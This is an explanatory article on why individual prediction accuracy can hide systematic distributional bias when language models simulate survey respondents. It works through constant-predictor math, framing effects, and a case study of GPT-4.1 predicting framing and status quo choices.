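# Why individual-level prediction accuracy can mask systematic bias in language-model simulations of people

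## What does it mean to simulate people, and what can be scored?

Social scientists, market researchers and software companies have begun to question large language models instead of people. They give the model a description of a person, ask it to answer as that person would, and treat the answer as data. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this social simulation, meaning the generation of data that researchers can use as if they had collected it from human subjects. It costs far less than a survey and needs no recruitment. Whether it works depends on how one checks it, and the most obvious way is to count how many people's answers the model got right.

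If seven of ten people choose option A and three choose option B, a model that predicts A for all ten is right seven times in ten, but it wrongly describes a population in which nobody chooses B. This error matters most when a well-known bias in human judgement favours A, because the model then appears to have captured the bias. Pilli and Nallur (2026) warn in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* that a model can keep choosing the biased option and score well while missing the true spread of human answers, and they then test for this.

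### How a simulation is run

Pilli and Nallur's own study illustrates the procedure. They had 1,648 people talk with a chatbot, which asked about their preferences in an everyday domain such as music and then gave them a choice. In one version, the participant takes the role of an assistant professor with a fair chance of tenure at a prestigious east-coast college, who can stay or move to a less prestigious west-coast college where tenure is more likely. The researchers then built a prompt for each participant containing the person's age, sex, ethnicity, country and employment status, followed by the transcript up to the choice. The language model generated the next reply, other language models coded that reply as one of the options, and the researchers compared it with the participant's actual choice.

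The persona is the description of the person in the prompt, and it can be brief or very detailed. Many studies use a line of demographics. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, include a participant's answers to hundreds of earlier survey questions, each with the options the person saw. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, use transcripts of two-hour interviews that average 6,491 words. Researchers must always keep the answer they want to predict out of the prompt.

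A simulated person's answer is a sample from a language model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) give the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. If "come" is replaced with "eat", "bananas" becomes more likely than "home". A persona changes which answers are probable in the same way.

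A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives A a probability $p$ and B the rest, the odds of A at temperature $T$ are $(p/(1-p))^{1/T}$. When $p$ is 0.7, the software picks A in 70% of calls at temperature 1, about 60% at temperature 2, and about 84% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%, so temperature zero means taking the most probable token at each step.

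In theory this makes the output deterministic, but in practice it is only nearly so. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to servers processing requests in batches, whose size changes with the load and slightly alters the arithmetic. The lab obtained 80 different completions from 1,000 runs at temperature zero, according to *GYROval* (2026). The problem is smaller for one-word survey answers, which vary at temperature zero only when the model gives two options almost equal probability, as *M-GATE* (2026) notes. Some recent models do not offer the setting. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*.

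Temperature affects how much a simulated person's answers can vary. Pilli and Nallur, like Toubia and colleagues, ran their main tests at temperature zero, which helps reproducibility but gives each persona its most probable answer instead of one sampled from the model's distribution. If the model gives A a 70% probability for every persona, everyone in the simulated sample chooses A. Differences among the simulated people can then come only from differences among the personas.

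Raising the temperature does not reliably restore the missing answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to give one answer with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. They ran the request 200 times at temperature 1, and every call returned the first answer. This is the same pattern as in the ten-person example, but in a real model and on a task that involves no persona or psychology.

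The last step is to compare the predictions with people's actual answers. For a choice between options, individual accuracy is the share of predictions that match the person's answer. For answers on a scale, Toubia and colleagues give partial credit. They divide the distance between prediction and answer by the scale's range and subtract the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 therefore scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. A perfect score should not be expected, because people do not always give the same answer twice. When Toubia and colleagues asked the same people the same questions again some weeks later, the two sets of answers agreed at 81.72% on this measure. Researchers often report a model's accuracy as a fraction of such a retest figure.

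### Three targets

Individual accuracy mixes several things a simulation might get right. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) separate them in *Item-Mean Surrogates* by splitting each person's answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's departure from that average. In the example, if A counts as 1 and B as 0, the average is 0.7, so each person who took A departs from it by +0.3 and each person who took B by −0.7.

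A simulation can have any of three targets. The first is the average answer or share, here 0.7. The second is the whole response distribution, meaning the share of people who give each possible answer; a simulation that matches it has distributional fidelity. The third is each person's departure from the average; a simulation whose predictions follow those departures has individual fidelity. With only two options, the average determines the distribution, so the first two targets coincide. On longer scales, two groups can have the same average but different distributions. For example, a group whose members all answer 3 on a five-point scale has the same average as a group split evenly between 1 and 5.

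Shuffling predictions shows the difference between matching a distribution and predicting individuals. A second model that predicted all ten people correctly would assign A to seven of them and B to three. Randomly reassigning those predictions among the same ten people would leave the average and the distribution unchanged, but most likely only one of the three people who took B would still have a prediction of B. Six predictions would then be right instead of ten, and the correlation between predicted and actual departures would fall from 1 to about 0.05.

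Shuffling the cards of the model that predicted A for everyone changes nothing, because every card says A. Its seven correct answers therefore never depended on which person was which. The model also beats the earlier shuffled set by seven to six, even though that set describes the group perfectly and the model does not. This happens because counting matches favors predicting the more common answer every time.

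Predicting every individual perfectly would meet all three targets, but imperfect prediction might not. Park and colleagues acknowledge in discussing their own work that a simulation can predict each person's answers well and still understate how much answers vary across the sample.

### From silicon samples to digital twins

The early work aimed to reproduce distributions of opinion. Argyle and colleagues took respondents from the American National Election Studies, a long-running political survey, wrote a short first-person backstory for each, and had the language model GPT-3 continue the text. They called the result a "silicon sample". They wanted to show that the model, given the right backstories, reproduces the patterns of opinion found in different groups of Americans, and they added that this "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual".

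GPT-3's aggregate results were close to the human results in some years and less so in others. Its average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 0.391, against a share of 0.404 among the human respondents. For Donald Trump in 2020 it was 0.472, against 0.412. The researchers also checked votes person by person and found agreement of 85% to 89% depending on the year, though among pure independents in 2020 it dropped to 53%, barely better than chance. They left individual matches out of their broader study of twelve survey questions, reasoning that the model draws answers at random, so only the overall distribution should be expected to agree.

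Later researchers simulated identifiable people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a digital twin as a simulation built from one individual's real responses and meant to answer new questions as that individual would. Park and colleagues built simulations of 1,052 US adults. In the revised version of their study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, personas that combine interviews and survey answers predict 72.8% of answers to the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Toubia and colleagues surveyed 2,058 people for about two and a half hours each and released the data so that others could build and test twins. Their own twins were 71.72% accurate, which is 88% of the rate at which their participants gave the same answers when retested.

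These scores measure individual accuracy, and they made the simulations sound more personal than the tests could establish. Researchers also did little testing of the other targets after they turned to simulating individuals. Ahn and colleagues examined 52 empirical papers that apply simulated answers. By their criteria, 35 checked only the average answer, 11 checked the distribution, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. All six used an averaged error or agreement score, and a prediction that is the same for every participant can score well on that kind of measure.

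### Two senses of "bias"

A cognitive bias is a systematic human departure from a standard of rational choice. One example is status quo bias, in which people favour an option because it is the existing arrangement. To measure it, Pilli and Nallur offered some participants the two college jobs as new positions and told others that one of the two was their current job. The size of the bias is the difference between the two groups in the share who pick a given job. A framing effect is measured similarly, but by changing how the options are worded or presented. A good simulation has to reproduce these biases because the people under study have them.

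Simulation bias is a systematic difference between simulated and human answers. It is distinct from the biases of the people being simulated, which an accurate simulation should reproduce. For example, if English people hold a mistaken view of French people, an accurate simulation of English people should repeat the mistake. Anthis and colleagues define simulation bias more narrowly, as systematic inaccuracy in representing particular social groups, but they make the same distinction.

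Simulating more people does not remove a bias in the simulation. Pollsters learned an equivalent lesson in 1936. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026), a paper from a company that builds audience simulations, recounts how the *Literary Digest* received 2.4 million mock ballots and predicted that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. The magazine's mailing lists came from telephone and car registries, which leaned affluent and Republican. George Gallup predicted the winner correctly from a sample of 50,000.

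A good simulation reproduces the cognitive bias at its true size and has little simulation bias. It can fail by understating the cognitive bias or by overstating it. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death and protects against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% refused, a pattern psychologists call omission bias, in which people give more weight to a harm from acting than to a larger harm from doing nothing. Only 4% of the digital twins refused, so the human bias nearly vanished and the simulation had a bias of about 41 percentage points towards the textbook answer. If A is the biased option, the model in the opening example overstates the bias, because it predicts A for all ten people when only seven chose it.

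Suppose 50% of people choose College A when both jobs are new, and 70% choose it when they already work there. The bias is 20 percentage points. A constant predictor, which gives everyone the same answer to a given version of the question, can't reproduce this bias at its true size. The difference between its answers is zero if it picks the same job both times and 100 points if it switches.

### Which target a use needs

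For some purposes the average is enough. A company with several product ideas may only want to know which to take to real customers first. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a test of one simulation method on 57 surveys about personal-care products. The simulated answers reproduced the human ranking of purchase intent at roughly 90% of the reliability of human retests. Such a ranking can be accurate even when the simulation makes large errors about how individual customers differ.

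Forecasting a vote requires knowing the distribution of votes. The model that predicts A for everyone gets the winner right in a seven-to-three contest but not the margin, which is what matters in a close race. Predicting the effect of a default also requires the distribution. For instance, an employer deciding whether to enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out needs to know how many more people would end up enrolled, which is a difference between two shares. A simulation that mixed up which employees opted out would still serve this purpose. Researchers who use simulations to plan experiments also need accurate effect sizes because, as Park and colleagues point out, an exaggerated effect leads to a recommendation of too few participants.

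Adapting an assistant to one user, by contrast, requires individual fidelity. Pilli and Nallur propose conversational systems that recognise when someone is likely to fall for a bias and step in. Such a system cannot work out whether its current user favours the status quo just from knowing that 70% of people do. A constant predictor would trigger the same warning for all ten users, including the three who would not have taken the biased option. A designer who found that acceptable could show everyone the warning without using a model.

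## How can a model that always picks the biased option score well?

A model that predicts the biased option for everyone scores well whenever most people choose that option, even if it has no information about them. Suppose people choose between A and B, where A is the biased option and a share $p > 1/2$ choose it. Suppose also, for now, that the personas contain no information that helps predict who will choose which option.

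The constant predictor answers A for everyone. It is right about all the people who chose A and wrong about all the others, so its accuracy is $p$. Its simulated population is 100% A and 0% B, while the real shares are $p$ and $1-p$. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|1-p| + |0-(1-p)|\big) = 1-p.$$

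The faithful sampler has no more information about individuals, but for each person it draws A with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$. Its prediction is right when the person's choice and the draw are both A, which has probability $p^2$, or both B, which has probability $(1-p)^2$, so its accuracy is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Its distance from the human distribution is 0, apart from chance variation in a finite sample.

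Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives the constant predictor's lead:

$$p - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = (2p-1)(1-p).$$

If a share $p$ of people choose A, a model that always predicts A scores higher than one that samples A with probability $p$, for every $p$ between one half and 1. When 70% of people choose A, the constant predictor scores 70% and the faithful sampler 58%, although only the sampler describes the population correctly.

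| Share choosing A | Constant predictor's accuracy | Faithful sampler's accuracy | Lead (points) | Constant predictor's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 50.5% | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 12 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 8 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 95% | 90.5% | 4.5 | 0.05 |

The constant predictor's lead in accuracy peaks at 12.5 points, when 75% of people choose A. The size of the lead doesn't show how much the predictor overstates A's share. It leads by 4.5 points both when 55% of people choose A and when 95% do, but it overstates A's share by 45 points in the first case and by 5 in the second.

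Many models will fall between these extremes. Suppose a model answers A for a share $q$ of people, regardless of who they are. Its accuracy is $(1-p) + (2p-1)q$, which rises linearly with $q$ when $p$ is above 0.5. With $p$ at 0.7, answering A for another ten percent of people adds four percentage points of accuracy. Up to $q = 0.7$, this also brings the simulated population closer to the real one. Beyond 0.7, it moves the simulated population further away, but accuracy keeps rising at the same rate until the model answers A for everyone. A researcher who chose between such models on accuracy alone would pick the one that overstates the majority most.

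Correcting a model that picks A 100% of the time so that it picks A at the true rate of 70% lowers its accuracy by 12 points. Dahiya notes a real trade-off of this sort, in which fine-tuning a model (training it further) on human responses improves its match to the distribution but can make it less accurate on single responses.

A model that always picks the biased option scores well only if that option is also the popular one. A bias that raises an option's share from 20% to 40% is large, but a model that always picked that option would be right only 40% of the time, and one that always picked the alternative would score higher. The model must also identify which option is popular. This may not be hard for classic psychology problems, because Pilli and Nallur acknowledge that they are so common in existing datasets that a model could be matching learned patterns.

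### More than two options

With several options, whose shares are $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_k$, the faithful sampler is right with probability $p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots + p_k^2$. The constant predictor does best by giving everyone the most popular answer, and its accuracy is then that answer's share, $p_{\max}$. This is never lower than the sampler's accuracy. Each $p_i$ is at most $p_{\max}$ and the shares sum to 1, so the sum of squares is at most $p_{\max}$. The two models tie only if all the options that people choose are equally popular. Even then, their distributions differ. With five equally popular answers, both models are right 20% of the time, but the constant predictor's distance is 0.8.

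*Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests simulations on a question about immigration from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. Among the real respondents being simulated, 7.5% answered "very bad", 14.8% "quite bad", 35.7% "neither good nor bad", 31.2% "quite good" and 10.8% "very good". A model that drew answers at random in these proportions would be right about 26.4% of the time. Answering "neither" for everyone would be right 35.7% of the time, even though its distance from the real distribution would be 0.64, because it leaves out the views of nearly two thirds of the respondents.

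A model that always picks the most common answer can beat a strong language model. *PrivacySIM* (2026) reports a test of how well language models predict people's privacy decisions. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro with personas, averaged 40.4% accuracy over five earlier studies, while a rule that gave every user the most frequent answer to each question averaged 48.8%. On the study of chatbots the margin was wider, 55.6% against 41.8%. The rule had an advantage because the researchers derived it from the human answers, including those of the users they were predicting. They conclude that general privacy norms predict behaviour better than their personas do. But the rule predicts that everyone will answer each question the same way, so its higher accuracy would be no reason to use it to describe the public.

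### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

A model can be wrong about option A by missing someone who chose it or by raising a false alarm, which means predicting A for someone who chose something else. Both errors reduce accuracy, but misses lower the predicted share of A while false alarms raise it. Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026), in *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights into the performance*, express this as an identity in which the actual number choosing an option minus the predicted number equals misses minus false alarms.

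In a binary choice, accuracy depends on the sum of the two kinds of error, while the error in the predicted share of A depends on their difference. Take 100 people, 70 of whom chose A. The faithful sampler wrongly predicts B for 30% of those 70, which makes 21 misses, and wrongly predicts A for 70% of the other 30, which makes 21 false alarms. These 42 errors cancel out, so the predicted share is still 70%. The constant predictor makes only 30 errors, but all of them are false alarms, so its predicted share is 30 points too high.

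Prediction errors that cancel out leave the overall shares unchanged. If people answer the same survey twice, and a tenth of the sample switches from A to B while another tenth switches from B to A, using each person's first answer to predict their second is only 80% accurate, yet the shares choosing A and B are the same in both rounds.

Simulating more people does not help the constant predictor, because its false alarms grow in proportion to the sample size. As Wang and colleagues increased the size of their simulated populations, the distance fell at first, then levelled off at around 50 to 100 people. When they drew samples of the same sizes from the real answers, the distance kept falling towards zero.

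### What accuracy guarantees about the distribution

Accuracy does put a limit on how wrong the distribution can be. If the predictions and the answers come from the same people, then

$$\text{total variation distance} \le 1 - \text{accuracy}.$$

To see why, let $M_i$ be the number of misses for option $i$ and $F_i$ the number of false alarms, among $N$ people. The predicted and actual counts for the option differ by $|F_i - M_i|$, which cannot exceed $F_i + M_i$. Each wrong prediction is a miss for the option the person chose and a false alarm for the option the model predicted, so adding $F_i + M_i$ over all the options counts every wrong prediction twice. If there are $E$ wrong predictions,

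$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i |F_i - M_i| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (F_i + M_i) \;=\; \frac{E}{N} \;=\; 1 - \text{accuracy}.$$

The same bound also follows from correcting the wrong predictions one at a time. Each correction moves one person from one option to another, which changes the distance by at most $1/N$. After $E$ corrections the distance is zero, so it was at most $E/N$ at the start.

The two sides are equal when no option has both misses and false alarms. The constant predictor meets this condition because the option it predicts has only false alarms and every other option has only misses. Its distance is therefore as large as its accuracy permits. If giving everyone the same answer is correct for 70% of people, no other set of predictions with that accuracy describes the population worse.

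Matching the distribution of answers guarantees very little about individual accuracy. Suppose seven of ten people chose A and three chose B, and a model predicts B for three of the people who chose A and A for everyone else. The predicted distribution is perfect, but the model is wrong about those three people and the three who chose B, so its accuracy is 40%. If no option has more than half the answers, accuracy can fall to zero. For example, if five answers on a scale are equally popular, a model that shifts everyone up one place and moves the people at the top to the bottom will match the share of each answer while being wrong about every person.

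The limit applies only to the people whose answers went into the accuracy figure. A researcher may measure accuracy on 200 volunteers and then simulate a whole country. The volunteers may differ from the country's population, and the model may do worse on people unlike them, so the accuracy figure does not limit the error for the country.

The limit can also show that a simulation has failed to predict individuals. Wang and colleagues first ran eleven models without personas on four questions and found distances from 0.128 to 0.831. The largest came from a Qwen3 model predicting how Chinese social media users reacted to the collapse of Luckin Coffee's share price. At that distance, the model could have been right about at most 16.9% of the users. GPT-4.1's distance on this task was 0.747, the same as a model would get by putting every user in a category that contained 25.3% of real users.

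They then added personal details a few at a time and tracked accuracy and distance. The first details usually improved both. On a question about party preference, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 27% of its starting value and its distance fell by 56%. Later details had less consistent effects. In 26% of all steps, accuracy and distance moved in the same direction, so one improved while the other got worse.

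In one of these steps, on the immigration question, the researchers raised the share of available details in the persona from 12.5% to 25%. The accuracy of a large Qwen3 model rose by 8.8% in relative terms, but its distance also rose, from about 0.20 to 0.22. The model had already predicted "quite good" too often, for 35% of people against a true 31%, and that share now rose to 44%. Most of the increase was offset by fewer predictions of "quite bad", a much less common answer among real people. Moving predictions from a rare answer to a common one produces more matches even if the model gets no better at distinguishing between people. Assigning the model's answers to people at random would have given 24.5% matches before the change and 26.4% after it, so some of the gain in accuracy may not have come from better predictions about individuals.

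On the Luckin Coffee question, the same model showed the opposite pattern at one step, where its accuracy fell by about 5% while its distance shrank by about a fifth. It had been putting too many people in one category and too few in another. The added details reduced both errors without making it better at identifying which people belonged in each category.

### How a framing effect becomes exaggerated or disappears

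A framing effect is the difference between two groups in the share of people who choose an option, so an error in either share affects the estimate. A model that gives everyone in a group that group's majority answer can overstate or understate the effect.

Suppose 70% of people choose an option under one wording and 30% choose it under another, so the true framing effect is 40 points. A model that predicts each group's majority answer is correct for 70% of people in both groups, but its predictions are 100% and 0%, an effect of 100 points. GPT-4.1 came close to this extreme on Pilli and Nallur's question about the two colleges.

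Now suppose 72% choose the option under one wording and 55% under the other, an effect of 17 points. Most people in both groups choose the option, so the model predicts it for everyone and its predictions show no effect. With groups of equal size, its accuracy is 63.5%, the average of 72% and 55%.

| | First wording | Second wording | Framing effect (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 70% | 30% | 40 | |
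| Majority answer for everyone | 100% | 0% | 100 | 70% |
| Faithful sampler | 70% | 30% | 40 | 58% |
| **People** | 72% | 55% | 17 | |
| Majority answer for everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 | 63.5% |
| Faithful sampler | 72% | 55% | 17 | 55.1% |

In both cases the model with the wrong effect has the higher accuracy. The majority rule exaggerates an effect when the two shares lie on opposite sides of 50% and erases it when they lie on the same side, regardless of the real effect's size. If 51% choose the option under one wording and 49% under the other, the rule turns a 2-point difference into a 100-point difference. If the shares are 95% and 51%, it reduces a 44-point effect to zero, with an accuracy of 73%.

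The option a bias favors is not always the one most people choose. Suppose 80% of people choose College A when they already work there, and 60% choose it when they work at College B. The status quo bias is 20 points. A model that always predicts people will stay in their current job predicts College A for 100% of the first group and 0% of the second. It makes the bias look five times as large as it is and is right 60% of the time, the average of 80% and 40%. A model that predicts College A for everyone is right 70% of the time and shows no bias. A researcher who relied on the more accurate model would conclude that the status quo makes no difference.

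### What an informative persona changes

So far the personas have carried no information. Real personas carry some, but it does not always affect the answers. Suppose the personas divide people into two equal groups, and 85% of one group and 55% of the other choose A, so that 70% still choose A overall. A model that draws answers in each group's own proportions is 62.5% accurate, up from the faithful sampler's 58%. But a model that gives each persona its most likely answer, as at temperature zero, still predicts A for everyone, because A is the more likely answer in both groups. Its accuracy stays at 70% and its distance at 0.30, the same as with blank personas.

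The result changes if the personas separate people more sharply. Suppose 80% choose A in a group that makes up three quarters of the sample, and 40% choose A in the remaining quarter. The overall share choosing A is still 70%, but the most likely answer in the smaller group is now B. A model that gives each persona its most likely answer is right 75% of the time and puts 75% of the sample on A, so the distance drops to 0.05. With two options, a persona affects this model's answer only if it moves the probability of A across 50%.

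Both examples assume that the model has each group's probabilities right. If it does, picking the most likely answer and drawing an answer at random from those probabilities give increasingly similar results as the personas become more informative. Once every person's probability of choosing A is close to 0 or 1, both methods give nearly everyone the right answer.

Accuracy close to 100% guarantees that the predicted distribution is close to the real one, whatever method produced it. At 98% accuracy, no answer's predicted share can be off by more than 2 percentage points. But this guarantee is weak for rare answers. Muñoz and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which 95% of people make the same choice. Predicting that choice for everyone is 95% accurate and misstates the shares by only 5 points, but it leaves out everyone who chose differently.

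High accuracy also guarantees less about framing effects, because the errors in the two groups can be in opposite directions and add up. With 95% accuracy in each group, the estimated effect could be 10 points too large or too small. A researcher would need an average accuracy of 99% to be certain that the estimate is within 2 points.

Simulations of people are not nearly that accurate. The 72.8% accuracy that Park and colleagues report guarantees only that the average distance across questions is at most about 0.27. Even a simulation that matched their participants' retest rate of 79.5% could have an average distance of 0.2. At these levels of accuracy, the true distance might be close to zero or close to the limit, so researchers have to measure it directly.

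### An older complaint in discrete choice modelling

Economists and transport researchers faced the same problem well before language models existed. They use discrete choice models to estimate how likely someone is to choose each of several options, such as driving, taking the bus or cycling. In the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), Kenneth Train splits the value a person gets from an option into a part the researcher can model and an unknown part the researcher treats as random. Two travellers with identical data may therefore choose differently, so the model gives each option a probability instead of predicting a definite choice.

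Some researchers nevertheless score these models by "percent correctly predicted", also called the hit rate. They assign each person the option with the highest probability and count how many people actually chose it. According to Muñoz and colleagues, Train objects to this statistic because it treats a person with a 99% probability of choosing an option the same as a person with a 51% probability.

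Rounding each prediction to the most likely option also distorts the shares. If a hundred travellers each have a 70% chance of driving and a 30% chance of taking the bus, the model forecasts 30 bus passengers before rounding and none after. Muñoz and colleagues warn that rounding overstates the more likely options and can, at worst, leave the rare ones with no predictions. In *A new framework for assessing classification algorithms for mode choice prediction*, Hillel, Bierlaire and colleagues (2018) found that assigning each trip in travel data a single mode produced 100 times fewer cyclists. Cycling may have a modest chance on many trips but be the most likely choice on very few.

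Even so, when Hillel and colleagues reviewed 63 studies that used machine learning to predict how people travel, 53 relied entirely on measures that treat each choice as certain. Such measures make sense when a system must make a yes-or-no decision about each case, as in Muñoz and colleagues' examples of passport gates and fraud detection. But choice modellers usually want totals. *Testing Predicted Choices Against Observations in Probabilistic Discrete-Choice Models* notes that managers use these models to forecast changes in market share or demand, while researchers often judge them by how well they predict choices in a holdout sample, which is data set aside for testing. *Modeling Stated Preference for Mobility-on-Demand Transit* (2018) adds that the standard model, the logit, is calibrated to match market shares, so its accuracy for individuals and for totals may differ, and which matters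 more should depend on the project.

Muñoz and colleagues propose scoring a model's probabilities without rounding them. A model that gives A a 70% chance scores 0.7 if the person chose A and 0.3 if not. This measure still rewards overconfidence. A model that gives everyone the correct 70% scores 0.58 on average, the same as the faithful sampler, but it would score 0.70 if it gave A a 100% chance. Log and Brier scores, which choice modellers also use, do not reward overconfidence.

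They also report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate among people who chose A and the success rate among those who did not. The constant predictor gets 100% and 0%, for an average of 50%, which is no better than chance. The faithful sampler gets 70% and 30%, so it also averages 50%. Balanced accuracy therefore removes the constant predictor's advantage but doesn't show which model reproduces the population's split between the options.

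A choice modeller who publishes a misleading hit rate still has the predicted probabilities and can add them up to forecast each option's share. If the model is a logit with a separate constant for each option, these forecasts match the observed shares in the data used to fit it. A language-model simulation at temperature zero reduces the probabilities to one answer per persona, so the researcher can't forecast shares this way unless they also recorded the probabilities.

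## What happened when models predicted framing and status quo choices?

Pilli and Nallur published two papers in 2026 on one set of experiments. One covers framing and status quo problems, and the other covers only the status quo problems. Together they report enough detail to compare GPT-4.1's accuracy on individuals with the population it simulated. Depending on the problem, the model predicted between 48% and 76% of choices correctly, and in most problems it did so by giving nearly everyone in a group the same answer.

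### The experiment

Each of the 1,648 participants faced one of six choice problems, three of which tested framing. In the risky-choice problem, an accident has trapped 100 people in a tunnel, and the participant picks either a plan that will certainly save 25 or a plan with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. A second wording describes the same plans by how many people will die. The attribute problem gives the distances to two restaurants in miles or in minutes. The goal problem offers a car or public transport for a ten-mile trip, and some participants also read a note on how much carbon dioxide commuters save by switching.

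The other three problems tested status quo bias and came from a 1988 study by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser. One is the choice between two college jobs. In another, the participant decides whether a highway commission should split its budget between car safety and road safety 60-40 or 50-50. In the third, the participant can invest an inheritance in a moderate-risk or a high-risk company. Each problem has a neutral version and two versions in which one of the options is already in place.

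Pilli and Nallur wanted to know whether mental load makes people more prone to bias. Before the problem, the chatbot asked participants either simple yes-or-no questions on an unrelated subject or a series of comparisons that they had to work out and partly memorise. In an earlier experiment on much the same question, reported in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025), Pilli and Nallur randomly assigned 756 people to a simple or a complex task.

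Human participants showed a significant status quo bias on the budget and college problems after both kinds of chat. Risky-choice and goal framing had significant effects only after the complex chat. The attribute and investment problems had no significant effect after either.

Seven models then predicted the choices from each person's demographics and transcript: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, a "mini" version of each, and the open models gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 and Qwen3. All of them date from 2025, so the results are for an earlier generation of models. The researchers tried three prompts. In the neutral prompt, they told the model only that it was a participant in a research study. In the second, they asked it to answer as naturally as a human would in everyday life. In the third, they told it to "be highly susceptible to cognitive biases" and to lean towards intuitive, sometimes irrational judgments.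 The results below are for GPT-4.1 with the neutral prompt unless stated otherwise.

### 85% accuracy with no dissenters

In one version of the budget problem, the commission already divides its money 50-50. Of the 137 people who read this version, 117 kept the split. GPT-4.1 predicted that all 137 would keep it. Its accuracy was 85%, but the simulated population left out the 20 people who wanted a change. Pilli and Nallur call the accuracy figure "misleading because the only alternative predicted and selected was the 50-50 option".

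The model could predict these choices well without accounting for status quo bias, because most people chose an even split anyway. When neither split was the status quo, 102 of 130 people (78%) chose 50-50. Making 50-50 the status quo raised that share slightly.

In another version, the commission already divides its money 60-40. The 110 people who read it split almost evenly, 56 to 54, and GPT-4.1 gave mixed predictions, 67 to 43. It was right about 55 people, or 50%, no better than if the same predictions had been assigned at random. Yet the total variation distance was only about 0.1, slightly better than the 0.15 in the version where the model was 85% accurate. Accuracy alone would suggest that the model simulated that version's readers far better than the 60-40 version's. But its predictions showed no knowledge of individuals in either version, and their overall split was slightly closer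 to the real one in the 60-40 version.

### How large the simulated effects were

Pilli and Nallur measure the size of a bias with Cohen's h, a standard way to express the difference between two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}.$$

The size of h runs from 0, when the two shares are equal, to about 3.14, when one is 0% and the other 100%. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The arcsine stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a given difference is easier to detect statistically. A rise from 50% to 60% gives an h of 0.20, while a rise from 90% to 100% gives 0.64.

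The table gives the effects in people and in GPT-4.1, together with the model's accuracy in the two groups that each effect compares.

| Problem | Earlier chat | h, people | h, GPT-4.1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice | Simple | 0.21 | 1.77 | 52% |
| Risky choice | Complex | 0.73 | 2.45 | 68% |
| Attribute | Simple | 0.29 | 0.65 | 46% |
| Attribute | Complex | 0.14 | 0.24 | 49% |
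| Goal | Simple | 0.23 | 2.22 | 52% |
| Goal | Complex | 0.57 | 1.98 | 73% |
| Budget | Simple | 0.78 | 1.50 | 70% |
| Budget | Complex | 0.79 | 0.89 | 69% |
| College jobs | Simple | 0.46 | 2.78 | 62% |
| College jobs | Complex | 0.58 | 2.77 | 66% |

GPT-4.1's effect is larger than the human effect in every row, often several times larger. Accuracy is a poor indicator of this exaggeration. In the row with the highest accuracy, goal framing after the complex chat, GPT-4.1's effect is more than three times the human one.

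In that row, GPT-4.1 was right about 59% of the people who had read the note on carbon dioxide and 86% of those who had not. Without the note, 38 of 44 people chose the car, and the model predicted the car for all 44. The paper's text doesn't give the counts for the group with the note, but one can calculate them from the printed values of h. The values fit if one adds half a person to each option's count, a common correction for shares of exactly 0% or 100%. The same method works for the simple chat.

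| Share choosing public transport | Without the note | With the note | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After the simple chat** | | | |
| People | 36% | 48% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11% | 100% | 89 |
| **After the complex chat** | | | |
| People | 14% | 39% | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 80% | 80 |

A city using this simulation to decide whether to print such notes on its bus timetables would expect most drivers to give up their cars. In the experiment, the note changed the choices of between a tenth and a quarter of people, and most of those who read it still chose the car. Predicting the car for everyone would have been slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1 after both chats (58% against 52%, and 74% against 73%), but it would have shown no effect from the note.

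Predictions of risky choice followed the majority rule even more closely. The same back-calculation shows that, after the complex chat, 64% of people chose one plan under one wording and 27% chose it under the other. GPT-4.1's predicted shares were 100% and about 5%.

The goal problem also shows that accuracy can rise sharply without better prediction of individuals. Pilli and Nallur gave GPT-4.1 three different amounts of information to predict the choices of the 44 people who had the complex chat and no note. Given only the choice problem, the model predicted public transport for all 44 and was right 14% of the time. With demographics and the role instruction, it predicted public transport for 31 of them, and accuracy rose to 43%. With the full transcript, it predicted the car for all 44, and accuracy reached 86%. Pilli and Nallur treat this as evidence that conversational context aligns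 predictions with human decisions. The transcript did bring the prediction for the group much closer to the real result. But the model predicted the same choice for everyone both with the choice problem alone and with the full transcript, so it did not distinguish between individuals in either case.

### Did everyone stay, or did everyone choose College A?

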